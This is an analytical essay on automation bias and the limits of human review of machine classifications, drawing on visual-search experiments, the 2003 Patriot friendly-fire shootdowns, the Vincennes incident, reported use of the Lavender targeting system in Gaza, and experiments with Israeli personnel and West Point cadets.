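This result counts against the idea that any bright box causes tunnelling, but the task differed from Yeh and colleagues'. The soldiers knew that a civilian might appear, and the civilian moved to attract attention. The software also marked about a third of the civilians walking around, so three or four false marks were usually in view. Based on Yeh and Wickens's results, such an unreliable cue should cause less tunnelling. The approaching figure was probably easy to find anyway, so a mark on it saved little searching.

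Recent attempts to repeat the original finding have been inconclusive. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, using a desktop screen, a headset and virtual reality, with a routine target and a rarer, more important one that was never cued. Cues improved the search, and people tended to follow wrong ones, but Warden describes the evidence for tunnelling only as a trend. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025) again included an unmarked high-priority object, this time resembling a homemade bomb, in a headset search by 35 people. Cues made the search faster and more accurate, and wrong cues caused errors, but the published analysis doesn't report separately how often people missed this object.

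A US Army laboratory provides better support for the original finding. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) describes an experiment the pair ran the year before. Participants played a tank gunner who also had to control a robot, and a belt of small vibrating devices signalled the direction of enemies but never of civilians. With reliable cues, participants hit more enemies and did better at their other tasks, but they noticed significantly fewer civilians.

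Most of those players relied mainly on the vibrations, so clutter on the screen is unlikely to explain the result. Chen and Terrence think the cues let people switch more efficiently between the gun and the robot, which left less time for looking at the gunner's view. If so, people missed the civilians because the alerts were good enough at flagging enemies that they could safely look away.

### False marks and missing marks

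Moving a detector's threshold usually reduces false marks but increases missing ones, or the reverse. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared the effects of these two errors on 140 students and online workers, who had to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. One group saw tank icons over some houses. The other group saw no false icons, but some tanks had no icon. Reliability ranged from 25% to 100% in both groups.

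People with false marks were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as people with missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Missing marks never made people do worse than they did without aid. People searched for longer and found the tanks themselves as more marks went missing, but they spent less time on each picture as false marks increased, which Monfort and colleagues suggest was because they gave up.

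That comparison is uneven. In the false-mark group, every real tank had an icon, so any tank that people missed was marked. Real tanks were also scarcer in that group, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. At 25% reliability, that group saw 9 tanks and 27 marked houses, while the other group saw 36 tanks. The people with missing marks also had the whole image in front of them, no time limit and nothing else to do.

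Chen and Terrence's 2008 experiment removed some of those advantages. Twenty-four students played the gunner while operating a robot and answering questions over a headset. Twelve had an aid prone to false alarms, and twelve had one prone to misses. Both aids were right in 12 cases out of 20. The last two columns of the table below show results averaged over three versions of the robot task.

| Aid | Enemies it signalled | False alarms | Enemies the gunner found | Civilians the gunner found |
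|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 of 10 | 8 | 66% | 36% |
| Prone to misses | 2 of 10 | 0 | 55% | 49% |

With the first cueing aid, gunners missed a third of the enemies even though it had signalled all of them. With the second, they found many enemies that it had not signalled. They also noticed more civilians, presumably because they watched the scene more. The groups were small, so these averages are rough.

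The effect of each aid depended on the person. In a questionnaire before the experiment, participants rated how well they could focus and shift their attention. Those who rated themselves highly did better with the aid prone to misses. They ignored some of the other aid's alerts, including true ones. Those who rated themselves low followed alerts readily, which worked well when the aid signalled every enemy. But they also took silence to mean that nothing was there, and did badly when the aid missed eight enemies in ten.

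Chen and Terrence report a similar interaction for civilians and call it statistically significant, but the test value they print, F(1, 16) = 3.6, corresponds to a probability of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The firmer result for enemies shows that Monfort and colleagues' ranking of the two kinds of error doesn't hold for everyone, and a busy reviewer may be unable to make up for missing marks.

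### Asking reviewers how they are coping

Monfort and colleagues' results suggest that an organisation could get misleading answers if it tried to find these problems by asking its reviewers. After each block of pictures, participants rated their trust in the aid, their workload and their remaining mental energy. Trust was similar in both groups, although people in one group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank.

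The ratings of mental energy were misleading. People with missing marks reported that the task drained them more, because they were working harder, and they performed well, while people with false marks reported less strain and performed badly. A manager who saw only the ratings would probably help the wrong group.

Participants were somewhat aware of problems, and trusted the aids less as reliability fell. But each person experienced only one kind of error and couldn't compare it with the other, and nobody asked them directly how many tanks they thought they had missed. In Chen and Terrence's experiment, people with high and low attention scores reported similar trust in the aid but used it in opposite ways.

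Self-reports can still show that reviewers are tired or dislike a display. To learn whether reviewers catch errors, an organisation needs cases with known answers. Some of those cases must be targets the software left unmarked, because a test with only marked items can't detect tunnelling.

### Why approving flags does not find misses

The people in these experiments could have seen the unmarked targets, because the whole scene was in front of them. But many classifiers sort a large collection and show their reviewers only the flagged items.

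Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 contain threats. It flags 80 of the threats along with 120 harmless messages. A perfect reviewer rejects all 120 wrong flags and confirms the 80 right ones, for a catch rate of 100%. The other 20 threats get through however careful the reviewer is, because the reviewer sees only flagged messages.

Write R for the share of real targets that the classifier flags, H for the share of flagged targets that the reviewer recognises, and U for the share of unflagged targets that the reviewer would find if they could see them. Then:

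targets found when the reviewer sees only flagged items = R × H

targets found when the reviewer sees everything = R × H + (1 − R) × U

If R is 0.8 and H is 0.95, a reviewer who sees only flagged items finds 76% of the targets. If U is 0.53, the rate at which Yeh and colleagues' participants found the device near a cued tank, a reviewer who sees everything finds about 87%, but has to read 10,000 messages instead of 200.

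These averages may barely change when a new kind of threat appears that the classifier has never learned, because the new kind is still rare. But R for that kind may be close to zero, and the reviewer of flagged items will then find almost none of those threats.

Lowering the classifier's threshold would bring some of the 20 missed threats into the queue, but also many more harmless messages. In Monfort and colleagues' study, participants searched less carefully as false marks increased, so the reviewer might begin to miss threats that the classifier had flagged.

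The other way to find misses is to have someone examine a random sample of the unflagged messages. In this example, about one in 490 of the 9,800 unflagged messages is a threat. A sample of 500 has roughly a 35% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample needs nearly 1,400 messages, about seven times as many as the reviewer handles in the approval queue. Even then, the examiner has to recognise the threat after reading hundreds of harmless messages. An organisation has to budget for this work separately, because a reviewer with a queue of flags to clear has no reason to open anything else.

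## Patriot crews and friendly aircraft in 2003

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong cues, but the participants aren't under attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The investigations give a fair idea of what the crews saw and what they could have checked.

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode ("in the loop") but can only stop shots in automatic mode ("on the loop").

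Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed in the early 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and software has more chances to misclassify something. The Army therefore told crews at first not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it against Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to manage each step of the interception. The Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode and kept using it.

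In 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles in Patriot's defended areas and some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths.

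Patriot crews mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 flights, or about once in every 20,000. But real missiles were so rare that these two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. The panel's public summary doesn't include the number of false tracks the crews dismissed, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of false tracks the crews caught.

### The Tornado

Just before three in the morning on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The aircraft had started to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

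The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software had chosen that symbol because the Tornado's flight path matched its criteria for such missiles and the aircraft had not answered an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

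The identification signal is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery queried the Tornado and got no reply. The software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew gained no independent evidence from it, though it may have looked like confirmation.

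The Tornado sent no IFF reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted one, which all coalition aircraft used. The RAF Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado, though, if the power failure had prevented both kinds of reply.

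The crew received almost no other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The RAF Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Waiting was the best check available to them, but also the most frightening, because a real anti-radiation missile would have come closer in those seconds. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little training on false alarms or on the weapons Iraq actually had.

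### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders in effect added a confirmation step. Batteries could stay in automatic mode but had to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

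The tactical director, supervising the batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

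The director either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. A person had completed the confirmation step without understanding that it was the approval to fire, and nobody had to say yes to a question such as "Fire at this track?"

It also seems that nobody on the ground had to judge whether the F/A-18 was friendly, since the crews believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a slightly different account from US Central Command, which found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The two accounts may be compatible if radar detections of the jet helped create the false track.

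The public accounts give less detail about time and information than they do for the Tornado. Hawley does not say how long the director had, but notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission from a higher headquarters. Operators could still have destroyed the interceptor in flight, and an Army board later decided that they had enough evidence to do so. They had received the same training as the first crew, which emphasized trusting the system.

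### Trust, training and vigilance

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who went on to lead a study of the shootdowns. They did not surprise him. He had written a paper in 1992 warning about automatic operation, and by his account one of the Army's investigators later said that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley also concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation much better than how many they will make or when.

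Hawley's diagnosis starts with too much trust in the system. Success in 1991 had led to complacency, and the Army taught crews to trust the system without question, although it was known to handle ambiguous situations badly. Long periods without an error make the problem worse, because people stop making checks that seem unnecessary.

Training should have prepared crews for the exceptions, but after the Gulf War the Army reduced both training and the experience level of its crews. It also relied heavily on rote drills, which teach people to follow a procedure but do little to help them notice when it doesn't fit. Supervising an automated system can take more expertise than operating a manual one, because the operator needs to understand how the system reaches its classifications.

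The last problem in the diagnosis is vigilance, which training can improve only so far. People are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of the current US rule on human judgement in the use of weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met as long as there was "a warm body" at the console.

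This diagnosis explains the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. With more expertise, the tactical director would probably have known what "ready" meant in automatic mode. A more sceptical crew might have waited before firing at the Tornado, but it would still have had a misleading symbol, a silent aircraft and a poor radio link. The Defense Science Board listed automatic operation and trust in the software as only one of three shortfalls. Another was the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The third was the weak sharing of information between air defence systems.

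*Machine Failing* looks further back, to how the Army bought the software. Its contractor, Raytheon, developed upgrades in a fixed sequence and didn't test whether operators could cope until near the end, when a redesign would have been expensive. On this view, training could not have solved every problem, because developers had left operators to deal with the cases the software handled badly.

### What the Army changed

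The quickest change came from the Air Force, which barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval after the second shootdown. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. Patriot did not have to stop any more ballistic missiles, so the new rule did no visible harm.

Later, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight of the system's engagement decisions. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system about its classification of a track. But according to Hawley, as of 2017, courses were not substantially longer and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of error kept appearing in tests, particularly when events did not unfold as expected.

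The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. That seems right for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. More operator control would be much harder to maintain in an attack by dozens of missiles at once, when a crew that checked each one could be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high degree of automation, but Patriot's automatic mode has few points at which an operator can influence a decision without taking over.

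Friendly fire remains a problem with other air defence systems. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed aircraft ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many causes, some of them systemic.

### Who was held responsible

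Neither the US nor Britain blamed the Patriot crew for shooting down the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, describes Central Command's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. US officials said the Tornado was misidentified because its IFF had failed. The RAF Board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules and operation. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

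The people involved in the F/A-18 shootdown fared worse. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though its public summary gave no details. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database quotes the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, who did not want anyone punished.

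The tactical director was not purely a liability sink, because the director could have stopped the interceptor. But the director had perhaps seconds to see that the system was not carrying out an order as intended, while the Army and its contractor had had years to change the system's logic. Some scholars would call this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a wider failure.

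### The Vincennes

The Patriot cases suggest that crews in combat trust the machine too much. The Navy's evidence points to a different error in an earlier shootdown that is often described as another example of such overtrust. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

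The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls automation bias a primary cause. In this account, the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner with a fighter icon, and the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as a fighter being half the size of an airliner.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives a different account of the label. The ship's identification supervisor saw an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. Another operator then entered "F-14" on the large display. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The supervisor's indicator had stayed pointed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.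 Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner, and its makers had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis radar operators also could not judge an aircraft's size, so the crew did not have the evidence that Crootof says they ignored.

There may still have been some automation bias. The supervisor accepted an indicator reading without checking that it belonged to the right aircraft, and people who later saw "F-14" on the display may have trusted the label more than they would have trusted a colleague's guess. But another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again. The reply contained only a code of the kind that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can use it too, and the coordinator remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

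The clearest conflict between the crew and the machine concerned altitude. Aegis recorded a steady climb, as one would expect from an airliner after take-off. In the last half-minute or so before the captain's decision, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The investigators compared the ship's tapes with what crew members remembered:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes crew members recalled |
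|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | about 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft; 11,000 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 6,000 to 10,000 ft |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 to 7,800 ft |

Some of these memories may date from after the launch. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. But the coordinator did report a descent before the launch, and the captain's air-warfare officer passed the reports on without checking the readout on his own console. The officer told investigators that data had meant little in that moment because "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues who had been reliable before. The captain was occupied with the gunboats and relied on the officer.

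The investigators suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously made the evidence fit an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They also considered a simpler explanation, that someone had misread the shrinking distance as a falling altitude. *Machine Failing* gives more weight to the design of the displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this.

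The study also describes a possible mix-up of track numbers. Aegis had changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and later gave 4474 to a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 after that would have heard about a descending plane. The Navy's investigators had ruled out one kind of confusion, where two aircraft share a track number on the data link, but their timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and getting an aircraft 110 miles away.

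A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered that unlikely, because an attacker could also have struck from 13,000 feet and the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it emitted no radar signals, but also because of how far from his own ship it would pass.

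Nobody was punished. Crist issued the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to verify the information, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* complicates that judgement by reporting that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it opened fire and that the admiral who gave permission did not know this. *Machine Failing* points out that the official report never mentions RCA.

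### How a check can fail in either direction

The Patriot crews accepted a machine's wrong classification, whereas the officers on the Vincennes accepted their colleagues' wrong reports over a machine's correct data. Calling the Vincennes error algorithm aversion would be a stretch, because the officers didn't look at the readout and so don't seem to have weighed and discounted it.

A check can therefore add mistakes as well as remove them, as the neutral reviewer of radar marks did. With e again as the machine's error rate and k as the reviewer's catch rate, write s for the share of the machine's correct answers that the reviewer overturns. If all mistakes are equally bad, the review reduces them only when:

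e × k > (1 − e) × s

If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, s, the share of correct answers the reviewer overturns, has to stay below about 0.8%, or the review will add more errors than it removes. In war, some mistakes are worse than others. A commander may accept many missed threats to avoid killing 290 civilians, but very few if a missile may carry a chemical warhead.

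*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, uses the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to illustrate how training and policy affect automation bias. Training people to trust a machine more or less mostly moves their criterion, so k and s fall or rise together. To catch more errors without overturning more correct answers, the reviewer needs better evidence or enough time to use it. The Patriot crew facing the Tornado needed a working link to the wider air picture or a few more seconds. The officer on the Vincennes needed a display that showed clearly that the aircraft was climbing, and a habit of checking it before passing on a colleague's report.

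## Lavender in Gaza and two experiments on over-trust

The Patriot crews had little time because missiles are fast. Reviewers checking a list of suspected militants face no incoming missile, so their organisation largely decides how long they spend on each name. In Gaza they spent about 20 seconds, according to an Israeli intelligence officer who did the job. The Israeli military rejects this account of its targeting, and two experiments with soldiers and cadets found less trust in machines than the account would suggest.

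### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) made the Lavender system public in the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. The system marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible targets. The article relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets.

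According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, along with their homes. The army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army knew that about 10% of the names were errors, and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

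An NZ Herald report describes Lavender's output as a percentage score for how likely someone is to belong to a militant group. Somebody has to choose a cutoff to turn these scores into a list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low enough cutoff could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. An officer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that number was a peak.

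The officers also described strong pressure for more names. Before the war, several people discussed an individual target and a legal adviser signed it off. Once it began, one officer said, superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets". *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, the prime minister asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. We can't tell from that total how many targets came from Lavender, but approvals had to be fast enough to keep up with it.

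### The military's reply

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system the newspaper described was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and did not contain a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. According to the statement, IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Commanders then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

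Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. In an earlier statement, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, the IDF had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A directive can also require an independent examination that busy officers don't carry out. The accounts conflict on whether Lavender scored people at all and whether the army had told officers they could skip the examination.

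The 20-second figure is the weakest of those reported because it describes one officer's habit. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) say in a footnote to their study of US Army cadets, *What is Human in Judgment?*, that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. The Guardian's story adds little independent support for the officers' accounts because, as Fortune (2024) reported, +972 had shared those accounts with the newspaper.

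More witnesses have come forward since. The documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians, draws on 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). The IDF replied that nobody can verify who these people are or whether they were involved. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a longer rebuttal in which the military again denied letting AI select targets. The objection to anonymous testimony is fair, although serving officers have obvious reasons to stay anonymous. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF gave no review times or rejection rates.

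Responsibility for a wrong name also depends on which account is right. Under the IDF's directives, the analyst verifies the target and the commander judges whether the strike is proportionate. If analysts had 20 seconds and no need to open the raw intelligence, they would be liability sinks under those directives. The commanders may not have known much more, since the NZ Herald says that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived.

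### What a 20-second check could catch

If the reported figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten reviewers could finish in less than three eight-hour days. At 20 minutes a name, they would need about five months. In a 2021 book written under a pen name, the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 had complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and these figures show how much proper checking slows approval.

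An error share of 10% would put 3,700 wrong names on the list before review. This isn't an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, since the army did not necessarily approve or attack everyone Lavender marked. The 10% also depends on who counts as a militant. If commanders decide that a loose connection to Hamas is enough, the error share falls without any change to the list.

How many of the 3,700 would the check remove? When a reviewer looks at only one attribute, the catch rate k has a ceiling:

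k = w × q

Here w is the share of wrong names that the attribute can expose, and q is the share of those that the reviewer notices. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 5% of the wrong names belonged to women. A reviewer who never missed a woman would then remove 185 wrong names and leave 3,515, which would be about 9.5% of the remaining list.

Making the reviewer more careful raises q, but q is already 1 in this example, and the problem is w. A man who has never had any connection to Hamas passes the check as easily as a Hamas commander does, however long the reviewer spends confirming that he is a man. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs a different kind of evidence, such as what the man does for a living or whether the phone that linked him to Hamas was really his.

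That evidence also has to come from a source other than the software's own inputs. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who sees only the name and the score cannot tell when the data behind them are wrong. RUSI's analysis recommends corroborating an identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the software rates it as nearly certain, and preferably even then.

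### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

Many legal scholars regard cases like this as examples of automation bias. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reported Israeli systems to challenge the assumption that such tools assist human decisions without influencing them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that writers on law and ethics often assume, without testing it, that officers will defer to a machine. People are often reluctant to rely on algorithms when the stakes are high, as they are in an air strike.

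Shereshevsky tested this with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They describe the method as a survey experiment in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Participants read simulated scenarios and judged intelligence that either an AI or human analysts had provided about a target.

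Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the paper, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each strike. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

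Neither the paper's abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, which matters a lot. If participants had approved 80% of strikes recommended by people and 70% of those recommended by software, they would have shown a clear preference for people's recommendations while still approving most of the software's.

"Algorithm aversion" may also be the wrong name for the result. An officer who trusts human analysts more than software is averse only if the software is at least as accurate as the analysts. Israeli personnel who had heard that Lavender was wrong one time in ten might reasonably have been wary of a replica.

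According to the abstract, the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which is encouraging. But the extra data may have improved participants' sensitivity or merely shifted their criterion towards approval, so the effect could be good or bad for oversight. Comparing approval rates by source can't separate these possibilities. The researchers would need scenarios in which they knew that the recommendation was wrong.

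Another possibility is that people barely use the machine's output. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants into realistic simulations involving lethal force and monitored what they did. The findings suggest that people may not consider a decision aid's data at all, although most researchers assume they will give it at least some consideration. People who ignore the aid avoid its errors but also get no benefit from it.

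### West Point cadets and enemy aircraft

Kahn and colleagues' experiment did include advice that was known to be wrong. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could go by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and with parts of the aircraft obscured.

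In most rounds, the cadets gave a first answer and then received a recommendation, which they could adopt or ignore. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst. The source had either been tested extensively or was still being tested, and the recommendation was either right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the cadets got no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

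The comparison group was 702 people who had done the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues drew them from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
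| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The cadets were about half as likely to take bad advice, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

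The percentages in the second row are lower because they appear to be shares of all AI advice, right and wrong. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have had AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. About half of that advice, or roughly 258 rounds, was wrong, and 20 out of 258 is 8%, close to the regression's figure.

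If that reading of the counts is right, the aversion figures are much less solid. The advice was right in about 258 rounds, and the study counts 229 of them as aversion. But even a cadet who was guessing would have given the right answer first in half of those 258 rounds, so right advice could have contradicted the cadet in only about 129. In at least 100 of the 229, then, the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the answer. The counts therefore don't establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

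The 8% also understates how much wrong advice would get through this kind of check, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, 23% of the cadets' answers were wrong before they saw the advice. Adding the 8% who switched gives 31%, so the cadets would catch about 69% of wrong advice. The same calculation shows the public catching about 34%. On these rough figures, most of the cadets' advantage as checkers came from being better at recognising aircraft, and a smaller part from being more sceptical of advice.

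Kahn and colleagues call the cadets better calibrated partly because they paid attention to testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. The public switched at nearly the same rate with or without extensive testing (11.7% and 11.4%). The overall switching rates in the paper's descriptive statistics are about twice as high as those in its text, so the levels are uncertain. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible, but it brought no benefit in this experiment because the researchers had randomised which advice was right, so the "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often.

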